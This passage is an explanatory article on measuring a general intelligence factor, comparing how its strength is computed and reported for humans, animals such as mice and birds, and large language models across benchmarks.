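# Comparing the strength of a general factor in language models, humans and animals

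## What a general factor is and how its strength is measured

People who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this tendency with a general factor, or g, the single statistical dimension that best accounts for the correlations among a set of tests. In people, researchers usually estimate that g accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance in scores, the standard measure of how much scores differ between test-takers. Researchers have since looked for a general factor in mice, birds and apes, and more recently in large language models. Most published estimates for language models are above the human range, while those for animals fall both above and below it.

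However, these percentages do not all measure the same thing, because researchers compute the strength of a general factor in at least four ways. The number of tests alone can change one of those figures by twenty points.

### From test scores to a correlation matrix

Suppose five people sit three tests, each with its own marking scale. The scores are invented.

| Test-taker | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
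|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 25 | 4 |
| B | 11 | 20 | 6 |
| C | 12 | 40 | 8 |
| D | 13 | 30 | 2 |
| E | 14 | 35 | 10 |

To correlate vocabulary with arithmetic, take each person's distance from the average on both tests. On vocabulary the distances are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. On arithmetic they are −5, −10, 10, 0 and 5. Multiply the two distances for each person and add up the products, which gives 30. Then square the distances and add them up for each test (10 for vocabulary, 250 for arithmetic), multiply those two sums, and take the square root, which is 50. The correlation r is 30/50, or 0.6. It can run from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation, and the marking scales drop out along the way. The same sum for the other pairs fills in the correlation matrix:

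| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Arithmetic | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Puzzles | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |

Every correlation here is positive, which psychologists call a positive manifold. The mean inter-test correlation, the average over the three pairs, is 0.5.

The rows of a score table can represent animals or language models as well as people. In mouse studies, each row holds one animal's learning speed on several tasks. *Dopamine D1 receptor density in the mPFC responds to cognitive demands* describes the usual method, which is to correlate the tasks, extract the main component, and score each animal relative to the other mice in the sample. For language models, each row is one model and each column is a benchmark, a standard set of questions with known answers. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treats 39 models this way and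 counts a correlation towards the positive manifold only if at least five models have scores on both benchmarks.

A row can even stand for a whole species, in which case researchers tend to write a capital G. Arden and Zietsch (2017), in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, list the uses of g and G among their concerns about this literature. Differences between species and differences within one species are separate matters, and a factor found in one need not turn up in the other. (Krakauer, confusingly, uses the capital for language models.)

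Whatever the rows represent, the general factor describes differences among them. Adding 20 points to every arithmetic score in the table above would not change any correlation, so a low-scoring group and a high-scoring one can have equally strong general factors. A single test-taker has no general factor, because a correlation requires several test-takers whose scores differ. For this reason, *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo et al., 2021) calls g "populational". It is a feature of the sample and does not measure how general any one agent is.

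### How Spearman drew a general factor from a table

The English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence* (1904), worked from a table not much bigger than the invented one. At a boys' preparatory school he had examination results in four subjects, a ranking of musical ability, and a test of pitch discrimination, meaning how small a difference between two tones a boy could hear. There were 33 boys, 22 of whom took music lessons. He found these correlations:

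| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

All the correlations are positive. Spearman was more struck by their order. With the measures in this sequence, the correlations nearly always shrink across each row and down each column, a pattern he called a hierarchy.

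A single common factor would produce this pattern. Suppose each boy's standardised score on test i is a weight aᵢ times one shared quantity g, plus a part specific to that test. If the specific parts are uncorrelated with g and with each other, the correlation between tests i and j is aᵢ × aⱼ. The weights are called loadings, and each one equals the correlation between its test and the factor. The ratio between two rows of the table should then be the same in every column. Dividing the classics row by the maths row gives 1.24 for French, 1.22 for English and 1.24 for music, which is close agreement for a sample of a few dozen schoolboys, but 1.47 for pitch.

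Spearman then estimated each measure's correlation with the general factor, corrected for measurement error. The correlations were 0.92 for French, 0.86 for maths and 0.70 for music. He squared them to estimate how much of the differences in each measure the general factor accounted for, which was 74 percent for maths and 49 percent for music. The correction raises such figures, so they are not directly comparable with uncorrected modern ones.

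Spearman also found correlations that a single factor could not fully explain. The same school had marks for Latin translation, Latin grammar, French prose and French dictation. The two Latin marks correlated at 0.66, the two French marks at 0.71, and Latin with French at 0.59 on average. If one factor explained all these correlations, the average between the languages should equal the geometric mean of the two correlations within them, about 0.68. It was only 0.86 of that. Squaring 0.86 gives 74 percent, and he attributed the remaining 26 percent to something specific to each language's pair of marks. Later psychologists called such narrower dimensions group factors, and modern models of test scores usually include one or more of them alongside g.

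Any table of correlations with only positive entries must have a general factor, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007) points out in *g, a Statistical Myth*. This follows from a result in algebra, the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which guarantees one dimension that describes more of the variance than any other and on which every test loads positively. The theorem doesn't determine how much more of the variance that dimension describes, so the factor's strength has to be measured separately.

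### Four measures of strength

Many animal studies, and Krakauer's study of language models, report the share of total variance in the first principal component. A principal component is a weighted sum of the test scores, each rescaled to a variance of 1. The first component uses the weights that give this sum the largest possible variance, given that the squared weights must add up to 1. That variance is λ₁, the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. With p tests the total variance is p, so the share is λ₁/p. The invented table has three tests and a λ₁ of 2.00, so the share is 2.00/3, or 67 percent.

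Common factor analysis fits Spearman's model instead. It estimates the loadings from the correlations and leaves out the variance specific to each test. The general factor's share of total variance is then the sum of the squared loadings divided by p. With three tests, this can be calculated by hand. Each correlation is the product of two loadings, so the squared loading for vocabulary is 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.48. The squared loadings for arithmetic and puzzles are 0.75 and 0.33. The sum is 1.56, and dividing by three gives 52 percent, which is fifteen points lower than the previous figure for the same five people.

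Those fifteen points come from noise. A component has to recover the scores themselves, so it includes some of each test's own error along with what the tests share. The statistician Radford Neal made a related point in a comment on *Factors of mental and physical abilities* (dynomight, 2021), an essay that had used the simpler method. The two approaches find the same dimension only if every test has the same amount of noise, meaning anything that affects one test alone, and there is rarely a reason to expect that.

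The share of common variance, or explained common variance, also leaves the tests' own variance out of the denominator. *The Bifactor Structure of the Emotion Expression Scale for Children* defines it as the proportion of all common variance that the general factor explains. To calculate it, one divides the sum of the squared general loadings by the sum of the squared loadings on all factors, general and group. In the invented table, a single factor covers everything the tests share, so this measure is 100 percent. It would still be 100 percent if the three correlations were all 0.05, because it only compares g with the group factors. This makes it a poor guide to how strongly the tests correlate.

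Omega hierarchical measures the general factor's share of the variance in the battery's total score, rather than in the separate tests. It is the square of the summed general loadings, divided by the variance of the total. In the example, the loadings sum to 2.14, whose square is 4.56. The total of three standardised tests has a variance of 3 plus twice the sum of their correlations, which comes to 6. Omega hierarchical is therefore 4.56/6, or 0.76. In *Negative Problems Orientation Questionnaire for Chinese Adolescents*, a value of 0.87 means that the general factor accounts for 87 percent of the variance in total scores.

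People sometimes use the wrong denominator. *Psychometric structure and score interpretation of the SCL-90 among Chinese first-year undergraduates* corrects code that had divided the figures for subscales by the variance of the full 83-item questionnaire. Even when calculated correctly, omega hierarchical and the share of common variance can differ for the same answers. In *Motor action observation evaluation questionnaire*, they are 0.548 and 0.441.

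Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, published enough detail on 591 language models and 12 tests to allow all four calculations. They fitted a bifactor model, with a general factor for every test and one group factor for knowledge and reading. They report a general factor share of 65.6 percent and an omega hierarchical of 0.94. Calculated from their printed correlation matrix, the first principal component explains about 76 percent of the variance. Calculated from their average loadings, the general factor accounts for roughly 80 percent of the common variance.

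| Measure | Formula | Invented scores | Ilić and Gignac's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of total variance, first principal component | λ₁ / p | 67% | about 76% |
| Share of total variance, common factor analysis | Σa² / p | 52% | 66% |
| Share of common variance | Σa² / (Σa² + Σb²) | 100% | roughly 80% |
| Omega hierarchical | (Σa)² / variance of total score | 0.76 | 0.94 |

(a stands for the loadings on the general factor, b for those on group factors.)

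So it matters a good deal which row of the table a published figure belongs to. Krakauer compares a first component that explains 90 percent of the variance in five benchmarks with Ilić and Gignac's 66 percent, from twelve tests, and a human range of 40 to 60 percent, and calls the two language model figures consistent. They may be, but about ten points of the gap between them plausibly come from the difference between the top two rows of the table. Part of the rest comes from the different number of tests.

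### How few tests inflate the first component

The effect of the number of tests is easy to derive if all p tests correlate with one another at the same positive r. By symmetry the best weights are then equal, at 1/√p each. The variance of the weighted sum is 1/p times the sum of all the entries in the correlation matrix. There are p ones on the diagonal and p(p − 1) entries of r elsewhere, so the variance comes to 1 + (p − 1)r. Dividing by the total variance p gives

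share of first component = (1 + (p − 1)r) / p

The same expression equals r + (1 − r)/p. Common factor analysis of this battery would give a share of exactly r. The extra (1 − r)/p is variance that the tests do not share, and it inflates the component's share substantially when p is small.

The table below works this out for three realistic values of r. The lowest, 0.185, is the average across 555 pairs of animal test scores in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier and colleagues, 2020). The middle value is the midpoint of the 0.45 to 0.50 range that Ilić and Gignac cite for people. The highest, 0.73, is their own result for language models.

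| Correlation between tests | 3 tests | 5 tests | 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 33% | 20% | 8% |
| 0.185 | 46% | 35% | 25% |
| 0.475 | 65% | 58% | 52% |
| 0.73 | 82% | 78% | 75% |

With three weakly related animal tasks, the general factor explains 46 percent of the variance. That is in the middle of the usual human range, although the correlation between the tasks is well under half the human one. Adding nine more tasks of the same kind lowers the share to 25 percent, even though the animals are the same. A human study with only three tests would report about 65 percent.

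Real correlations are never all equal, but with their mean in place of r, the formula gives a minimum for the first component's share that is usually close to the actual share. For Spearman's six measures, the mean is 0.61, and the formula and a full calculation both give 68 percent. Krakauer analysed four benchmarks separately in four successive periods of model development. In three of the periods, the mean correlations were 0.72, 0.90 and 0.73, and the formula gives 79, 92 and 80 percent, the same shares he reports. In the remaining period, which had only four models, the formula gives 57 percent and the actual share was 64 percent. In batteries like these, the percentage adds almost no information to the mean correlation and the number of tests.

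Two studies of wild birds illustrate this. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* reports on 38 pied babblers that took three learning and self-control tasks. One pair of tasks correlated at 0.65, while the other two correlations, 0.29 and 0.14, were not statistically distinguishable from zero. The first component still accounted for 59.5 percent of the variance, close to the 57 percent the formula predicts and more than people usually show on a full intelligence battery. In *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task*, 36 birds completed four tasks. None of the six correlations was significant, one was slightly negative, and their average was 0.09, yet the first component accounted for 41.4 percent of the variance.

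Shalizi makes a similar point with simulations. He filled correlation matrices for five imaginary tests with random numbers between 0 and 1, so that no common cause lay behind them, and fitted a single factor to each. Over a thousand runs, the factor described 47 percent of the variance on average. With six tests, it described 43 percent. These results need care when compared with the human figure, because the random correlations were not small. The first matrix he prints has a mean correlation of 0.46, about the same as a human battery. The simulation shows that a share near 45 percent follows from correlations of that size, whatever their origin. When Shalizi restricted the random correlations to between 0 and 0.5, the average share dropped to 29 percent.

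He also dropped the one test in his first matrix that fitted the factor badly, which raised the share from 56 to 68 percent. Removing tests for this reason produces a stronger general factor but adds no information about the test-takers.

### Small groups and parallel analysis

Chance also inflates the first component, especially when there are few test-takers. Once the analyst has subtracted each test's average, the scores of n test-takers can vary in at most n − 1 independent directions. Four test-takers therefore leave at most three eigenvalues above zero. These account for all the variance, so the largest accounts for at least a third of it, however many tests the battery has. With three test-takers, the minimum is a half. Krakauer's earliest period has three models and his latest has four.

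The floor assumes that variance is spread evenly over the available directions, which in practice it is not. Random scores always line up a little by chance, and the first component is by construction the direction in which they line up most. The psychologist John Horn proposed parallel analysis in 1965 to estimate how large a component chance alone would produce. The analyst shuffles each test's scores among the test-takers separately, which keeps each set of scores intact but destroys any real relation between tests, and then computes the eigenvalues. After repeating this thousands of times, the analyst keeps a component only if its eigenvalue in the real data exceeds, say, 95 percent of those from the shuffled data.

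Krakauer ran 10,000 shuffles for each of several batteries. Dividing his 95 percent thresholds by the number of tests turns them into shares of variance:

| Test-takers | Tests | Share that shuffled data exceed one time in twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 4 | 45% |
| 19 | 5 | 41% |
| 8 | 4 | 61% |
| 7 | 4 | 64% |
| 7 | 5 | 58% |

When the scores of seven test-takers on four tests are shuffled at random, the first component accounts for at least 64 percent of the variance about once in twenty tries. Krakauer's first components passed this kind of test in all seven analyses where he could apply it, so the general factor in those models is not just a result of small samples, though the test does not establish its exact size. He could not run the test for the latest period, which had four models and four benchmarks, and he describes the pattern there as a descriptive observation. The first component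 in that period accounted for 64 percent of the variance, a share that shuffled scores can reach by chance even with seven models.

Many researchers use a laxer rule and keep any component with an eigenvalue above 1. This rule can't test for a general factor, because the eigenvalues of a correlation matrix average 1, so the largest exceeds 1 whenever any correlation differs from zero. Both bird studies mention eigenvalues above 1 for their leading components. The 41.4 percent from 36 birds on four tasks is probably not far from what shuffled scores would give, judging by the 45 percent threshold for 22 test-takers. The threshold for 36 would be somewhat lower.

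The habit is common in animal research. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, cites three earlier batteries with fifteen correlations each, of which eight, six and twelve were below 0.25. Such studies typically had fewer than 20 animals, yet single-factor explanations persisted. *The Evolution of Cognitive Control in Lemurs* took more care by comparing its eigenvalues with those from resampled and simulated data. Two components passed this test, explaining 38.5 and 29.7 percent of the variance, and one of the four tasks belonged to the smaller component. A first component that explained nearly 40 percent of the variance was therefore compatible with there being no single factor across the battery.

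Parallel analysis counts dimensions but does not measure how strong they are. Ilić and Gignac also cite research in which it gave the wrong number in about a quarter of cases, and the same may have happened with their own data. The analysis indicated one dimension, but a one-factor model fitted the correlations badly. The fit became acceptable only after they added the group factor for knowledge and reading and three extra links between pairs of similar tests.

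### The mean inter-test correlation as a common yardstick

The plain average of the correlations between tests is the fairest single number for comparing people, animals and machines. It stays about the same as tests are added, provided the new tests resemble the old ones. It uses no weights fitted to the data, so for unrelated tests it averages zero across samples however few the test-takers, although a single estimate from a small group can be far from zero. It is also easy to calculate from a published correlation matrix. Poirier and colleagues based their animal review on pairwise correlations in this way, and warned that methods such as principal component analysis can produce spurious results when researchers apply them incorrectly.

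Where a study prints only the share of its first component, turning the formula round gives an approximate mean correlation:

r ≈ (p × share − 1) / (p − 1)

A first component that explains 45 percent of the variance corresponds to a mean correlation of 0.40 if there are twelve tests, but only 0.175 if there are three. These conversions overestimate the mean correlation when the correlations are unequal, because unequal correlations increase the first component's share of the variance.

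The size of the gap between language models and people depends on the measure used. The mean correlation between tests is 0.73 for language models and 0.45 to 0.50 for people. Ilić and Gignac put omega hierarchical at 0.94 for language models and in the middle to high 0.80s for people, so the gap seems much smaller. However, omega rises with the number of tests, because the parts of the scores specific to each test partly cancel in the total, and with a dozen tests it is already close to its maximum of 1. Twelve tests linked by a single factor and correlating at only 0.185 would have an omega hierarchical of 0.73, while three such tests would have 0.41.

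A mean correlation can also hide clusters of tests. If six tests form two clusters of three, with correlations of 0.9 inside each cluster and 0 between them, the mean is 0.36 even though no factor runs through all six. Studies should therefore report the full correlation matrix with the mean, or at least the lowest correlations. Ilić and Gignac's correlations range from 0.35 to 0.99. The size of the mean also depends on which coefficient a study averaged. The babbler study used Spearman's rank correlation, and the study of 36 birds used Kendall's, which normally gives smaller values for the same relationship. The 0.09 for those birds would probably be nearer 0.14 on the ordinary scale.

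## The human figure of 40 to 50 percent

Researchers who compare animals or language models with people nearly always put the general factor's share of the variance in people at 40 to 50 percent. Ilić and Gignac take this range from *Genetic foundations of human intelligence* (Deary, Johnson and Houlihan, 2009), a review of research on heredity and test scores. The review gives the typical share as "around 40% to 50% (or even more)" but doesn't specify a measure of strength or a number of tests. Its evidence is a 1993 survey in which the American psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 data sets from across the twentieth century. The range is therefore a rule of thumb for a large and mixed literature.

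### Carroll's three levels

Carroll arranged mental abilities in a hierarchy, with the general factor (g) at the top, group factors such as short-term memory and processing speed below it, and the narrow abilities that single tests measure at the bottom. Psychologists later combined this scheme with the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn to form the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, a recent version of which has about 16 group factors. *More than “just 1 g”?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this model with Spearman's, which had only g and the tests.

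In 1938 Louis Thurstone proposed replacing g with a set of separate primary abilities. But Deary and colleagues point out that these abilities correlated positively with one another, and that Thurstone's own data contained a strong general factor.

Researchers can use the hierarchy to divide the differences in scores on a single test by source. More than 2,000 American children and adolescents took ten tests from the WISC-IV, a version of the widely used Wechsler intelligence scale for children. On the vocabulary test, the general factor accounted for 50 percent of the differences in scores and a verbal group factor for another 19 percent. Nearly all the rest, 31 percent, was specific to that test. On Block Design, in which children copy patterns with coloured cubes, the general factor accounted for 42 percent and a nonverbal group factor for 8 percent, while 49 percent was specific to the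 test.

### One battery, five measures

Across all ten tests, 54 percent of the variance was shared between tests, and the general factor accounted for 71 percent of that shared variance, or 38 percent of the total. The example, which Deary and colleagues chose for its "very ordinariness", is therefore just below the 40 to 50 percent they quote.

For the same children, the first principal component would account for between 40 and 50 percent of the variance. The tests' loadings on g average 0.62, which by itself implies a mean correlation between tests of about 0.38. The group factors add roughly 0.03 if the tests in each group load equally on their factor. With ten tests and a mean correlation of 0.41, the formula for the first component gives 47 percent. Omega hierarchical is 0.82, which is the square of the summed loadings on g (38.4) divided by the variance of the total score (about 47).

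| Measure | Children, ten WISC-IV tests | Language models, twelve benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of total variance, first principal component | about 47% | about 76% |
| Share of total variance, common factor analysis | 38% | 66% |
| Share of common variance | 71% | roughly 80% |
| Omega hierarchical | about 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Mean inter-test correlation | about 0.41 | 0.73 |

The language models have the stronger general factor in every row, but the gap is nearly 30 points in the first two rows and only about 9 in the third. The 0.82 is slightly below the mid to high 0.80s that Ilić and Gignac give for people, based on studies of the adult Wechsler scale and other batteries.

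### Samples from 31 non-Western countries

Most of the classic data come from Europe and North America. In *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, Warne and Burningham (2019) looked for existing correlation matrices and data files from non-Western, non-industrialised countries and found 97 usable samples with 52,340 people. They publicly registered their methods, including two rules for deciding how many factors to keep, before analysing the data. A rule that is too lax or too strict can make a general factor artificially easy or hard to find.

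The initial analysis found a single factor in 71 of the samples. The other 26 had several factors, and analysing the correlations between those factors yielded one general factor in 23 of them. The remaining three were ambiguous or impossible to analyse further. On average, the first factor explained 45.9 percent of the variance, which the paper describes as similar to Western results.

The shares varied widely around that average, with a standard deviation between samples of 12.9 points. If they roughly follow a bell curve, about a third lie below 33 or above 59 percent. Some of this variation is probably chance, since the median sample had only 170 people. Some of it comes from the choice of tests. The highest share, 86.3 percent, came from a battery of four tests. In notes on the paper at Hypothes.is (2019), a site for annotating documents, Warne points out that three of the four were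 written verbal tests and that such a strong factor was almost inevitable.

The same notes suggest that the 45.9 percent may be the share of variance explained by the first principal component. The verbal tests correlated with one another at no more than 0.89, and with the fourth test, numerical ability, at no more than 0.81. The average correlation therefore can't exceed 0.85, and a common factor would explain at most about 85 percent of the variance. The first principal component could reach 86.3 percent because it also includes some of the noise in each test. If the 45.9 percent was calculated the same way, it corresponds to a mean correlation of about 0.35 in a battery of six tests, or 0.40 in a battery of ten.

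Several of the data sets came from sceptics, who had reason to include tests that would form a separate factor, and nearly all of these produced a general factor too. This weakens the objection that some of the data came from researchers who wanted to find g. A better objection is that the general factors in different data sets may not be the same factor. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, raised this about an early version of the paper.

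### Whether different batteries find the same factor

To test for this, researchers need people who have taken several batteries. In *Just one g*, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) studied 436 such adults, aged 18 to 79, most of them twins raised apart or their relatives and spouses. Over a week, they took 42 tests from three batteries, which different groups of psychologists had designed with different ideas of what to measure. One battery emphasised inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, another emphasised the visualisation of patterns, and the third was the adult Wechsler scale. The researchers fitted a separate general factor to each battery and estimated the correlations between the three factors at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

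Part of this agreement is unsurprising. Samuel Wilks proved in 1938 that the correlation between two weighted sums of positively correlated tests approaches 1 as the number of tests grows, as long as all the weights are positive. If two batteries of 14 tests have a mean correlation of 0.38, both within and between them, their total scores will correlate at about 0.90, whatever the reason for the correlations. Johnson and colleagues also estimated correlations between underlying factors, which removes the noise in the scores and brings the figure closer to 1. Beyond this, they found that tests from different batteries were as closely related as expected from a single shared g, and that no battery had a general factor of its own.

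We can infer little from this about how strong the factor is. Averaging the squares of the published loadings gives a general factor share of 42 percent for the first battery, 35 percent for the second and 38 percent for the Wechsler scale. The overall figure is 38 percent, the same as for the WISC-IV children. Johnson and colleagues, however, cite Carroll's generalisation that g accounts for "perhaps half" of the variability. Individual loadings ranged from 0.31, for tracing a path through a grid of dots, to 0.85, for working out relationships in a family tree. The percentage can therefore vary with the tests used, even when the people and their general factor are the same.

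### The average correlation between human tests

Ilić and Gignac put the mean inter-test correlation in people at 0.45 to 0.50 and cite two papers, neither of which is an obvious source for it. Detterman and Daniel (1989) studied how the correlations change with ability. *Intelligence and the Differentiation Hypothesis* (Deary, Egan and colleagues, 1996) reports that their average correlations on the adult Wechsler scale ranged from 0.56 among people with IQs below 78 to about 0.25 among those above 107. None of the averages for the five ability groups falls between 0.45 and 0.50. *The association between intelligence and face processing abilities* (Walker, Palermo and colleagues, 2023) is a meta-analysis that mainly reports correlations between intelligence and tasks such as remembering faces. These range from 0.20 to 0.42 after correction for measurement error.

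Other data suggest a slightly lower figure. The encyclopedia article *g factor (psychometrics)* reproduces loadings of 0.48 to 0.83 for eleven adult Wechsler tests. The squared loadings average 48 percent. The loadings match a first principal component, so the mean correlation is about 0.43.

Genetic studies of cognition give an even lower figure. These studies search the genomes of many thousands of people for variants associated with test performance, and they often combine cohorts that took different tests. *Genetic Overlap between General Cognitive Function and Schizophrenia* (Ohi, Sumiyoshi and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual method, which is to take the first principal component of tests from at least three areas, such as verbal memory, working memory and processing speed. In one large consortium, whose cohorts had eight tests on average, this component accounted for about 40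 percent of the variance. That is the bottom of the standard range, and with eight tests it corresponds to a mean correlation of only about 0.31.

For a varied human battery, 0.4 is probably a safer round number than 0.45 to 0.50. Using 0.4 makes the gap between people and Ilić and Gignac's language models, whose figure is 0.73, a little wider than their paper reported.

### Why some authors quote 40 to 60 percent

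Krakauer's human range of 40 to 60 percent is compatible with the same evidence. The 2009 review allows for it with the words "or even more", and individual studies report both higher and lower figures. Deary and colleagues listed results going back to the 1930s in their 1996 paper. At the low end, the first factor explained 12 percent of the variance among 15-year-old boys on ten tests. At the high end, a study gave the Army Alpha, an American military test from the First World War, to the same people twice, and the first component explained 53 percent of the variance at age 19 and 63.4 percent at age 50.

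Short batteries also raise the figure, and so does leaving random error out of the total variance. The 1996 paper's figure for g, "over 50%", is a share of the *reliable* variance, which excludes that error. If a fifth of the variance in each test is error, a factor that explains 45 percent of all the variance explains 56 percent of the reliable part. Only the 45 percent figure is comparable with an uncorrected figure for mice or language models.

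### What the human studies have in common

Despite these differences, human estimates are fairly comparable with one another, because psychologists have settled on similar ways of choosing tests and preparing scores.

Human test batteries are designed for variety. The Wechsler scales mix vocabulary, arithmetic, puzzles and speeded copying, and the genetic studies deliberately sample several areas. Arthur Jensen explained in *The g Factor* (1998) that, with the number of tests held constant, the part of each score that is specific to one test grows as the battery becomes more varied. When the tests resemble one another, they share some of that specific variance, which can strengthen the first factor, as it probably did in the four-test battery with the 86.3 percent figure.

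Psychologists also usually adjust scores for age. Suppose two tests are unrelated among children of the same age, but raw scores on each correlate at 0.7 with age. In a sample of mixed ages, the two tests will correlate at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, because older children do better on both. That is as high as the correlation people usually quote for adults. Johnson and colleagues corrected all 42 tests for age and sex before looking for a general factor. Haworth (2009) pooled six twin studies from four countries, with participants aged 6 to 71, and standardised the g scores and corrected them for age within each study.

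Finally, every human sample contains only one species, and adding another would have much the same effect as mixing ages. If people and macaques took the same battery and the people did better on every test, the difference between the groups would raise every correlation. The general factor would then look stronger, even if the correlations within each species were unchanged.

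## General factors in mice, primates, birds and other animals

Researchers look for a general factor in animals much as they do in people. But an animal first has to learn each task, which can take days. Many batteries therefore contain only three to six tasks, and many samples only a few dozen animals. Both limits inflate the share of variance that the first component explains, so we can't compare the published percentages directly with the 40 to 50 percent found in humans.

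### Five learning tasks for mice

The most sustained work comes from the laboratory of Louis Matzel, a psychologist at Rutgers University. Kolata, Light and colleagues (2010), in *A Dopaminergic Gene Cluster in the Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Performance*, describe its standard battery of five learning tasks:

- In the Lashley III maze, a hungry mouse learns a route through connected alleys to a food pellet. The researchers count its wrong turns.
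- In passive avoidance, a bright light and a siren come on when the mouse steps off a platform. Its score is how long it waits before stepping down the second time, relative to the first.
- In the water maze, the mouse swims in darkened water until it finds a hidden platform, guided by patterns of light on a surrounding curtain.
- In fear conditioning, a tone precedes a mild shock to the feet. The score is how much the mouse freezes when it hears the tone again.
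- In odour discrimination, three scented food cups change places between trials, and only the coconut-scented one has food within reach. The researchers count visits to the wrong cups.

These tasks have little in common apart from learning. Hunger motivates the mice in the first and last tasks, and discomfort motivates them in the other three. A mouse that is merely hungrier than the rest should therefore do better on two tasks at most. The laboratory also uses a genetically varied strain, because the inbred mice common in other research differ too little from one another.

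In the first study, 56 mice took a battery of this kind, and a single factor explained 38 percent of the variance in their performance (Sauce and Matzel, 2013, *The causes of variation in learning and behavior*). Kolata and colleagues later tested two groups of 30 mice each, and the first component explained 41 percent of the variance in one group and 42 percent in the other. Across the laboratory's experiments, the figure ranges from 38 to 43 percent (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024, *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*).

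The general factor in these mice is clearly weaker than in people, although Kolata and colleagues call their result very similar to the 38 to 50 percent of variance typical of human batteries. Human batteries usually have more tests, which lowers the share for a given mean correlation. With five tasks, the 38 to 43 percent found in the mice corresponds to a mean correlation of about 0.23 to 0.29. Five human tests with a mean correlation of 0.4 would give 52 percent.

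The first component in the mice is probably not due to chance. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of 19 test-takers on five tests, the first component exceeded 41 percent of the variance only one time in twenty, and the threshold for 30 mice would be lower. The agreement between the two groups is also some evidence against chance, although the loadings were less stable than the totals. Passive avoidance loaded at 0.57 in one group and 0.90 in the other.

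The laboratory also checked whether the factor merely reflected calmer mice doing better at every task. Measures of stress reactivity did not load on the factor, and an anti-anxiety drug did not change its structure. Sauce and Matzel describe two further tasks designed to test reasoning. In one, the mice had to search a branching maze efficiently. In the other, they first learned that each of several small plastic animals signalled food under a particular object. They were then shown an unfamiliar object and had to infer that the food was under the only unfamiliar object among the choices. Performance on these tasks correlated with the mice's general learning scores at 0.60 and 0.44.

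A total score is less noisy than a single task, so we should expect these correlations to be higher than the mean of about 0.26 between single tasks. If a sixth task correlated at 0.26 with each of the original five, it would correlate at about 0.41 with their total. The correlation of 0.44 is therefore roughly what we would expect from another task of the same kind, while 0.60 is higher.

### Why other mouse studies report different percentages

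*Dopamine D1 receptor density in the mPFC responds to cognitive demands*, another paper from Matzel's laboratory, reports results from two samples of mice tested on the same battery without fear conditioning. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.23 in both samples, although the general factor explained 31 percent of the variance in the sample of 98 mice and 43 percent in the sample of 32.

The paper describes both figures as the variance explained by a first principal component, but the first figure, 31 percent, can't be. With four tasks and a mean correlation of 0.23, the first principal component must explain at least 42 percent of the variance. The loadings behind the 31 percent almost exactly match those of a common factor. The twelve-point difference between the figures therefore comes from the method, and the two groups of mice had equally strong general factors.

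Working outside Matzel's laboratory, Galsworthy and colleagues (2005) used their own battery to study the reliability, heritability and general factor of mouse cognition. *A Modular Mind?* (Amici, Barney and colleagues, 2012) reports that the general factor explained 23 to 44 percent of the variance in mouse studies, including this one. *Do Cleaner Fish (Labroides dimidiatus) Have General Cognitive Ability?* (Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf, 2023) gives a pooled estimate of 27 percent for 1,144 laboratory mice. Some mouse batteries had as many as nine tasks, and adding tasks tends to lower the general factor's share of variance, so a pooled share below Matzel's doesn't by itself imply weaker correlations.

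Amici and colleagues also object that supposedly diverse mouse tasks are "basically all spatial", which would make scores on them correlate because of spatial ability rather than general ability. The description fits the two mazes in Matzel's battery, but it fits fear conditioning and odour discrimination much less well.

The clearest contrary result comes from *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* (Rochais, Schradin and Pillay, 2023), which tested 143 wild mice in a South African nature reserve. The researchers measured how long each mouse watched a moving laser dot, how many food wells it uncovered, and how quickly it learned to push open a door to get back to its nest. The mice then had to learn which of two doors was unlocked, and relearn this when the researchers switched the doors. In the last task, they had to go around a transparent wall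 to reach food.

No two tasks correlated significantly. The analysis produced three components, the first of which explained 20.4 percent of the variance. Six unrelated measures would give 16.7 percent, so the mean correlation was at most about 0.04. The transparent-wall task did not load positively on the first component. That component did not predict which mice survived the dry season, although scores on some single tasks did.

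This result is uncertain, partly because only 63 of the 143 mice took the transparent-wall task and only 78 took the relearning task. If the software filled in the missing scores with averages, as it does by default, it pulled the correlations towards zero. The wild mice also differed from one another in age, experience and hunger in ways that laboratory mice do not. Still, this was one of the larger animal samples, and it showed almost no general factor.

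Rochais and colleagues used two criteria for a general factor: every task had to load positively on the first component, and that component had to explain more than 30 percent of the variance. Their data met neither criterion, but the 30 percent rule is a poor one because the percentage depends partly on the number of tasks. Three unrelated tasks would pass with 33 percent, while twenty tasks with a mean correlation of 0.25, about the same as in Matzel's mice, would fail with 29 percent.

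### Monkeys and apes within one species

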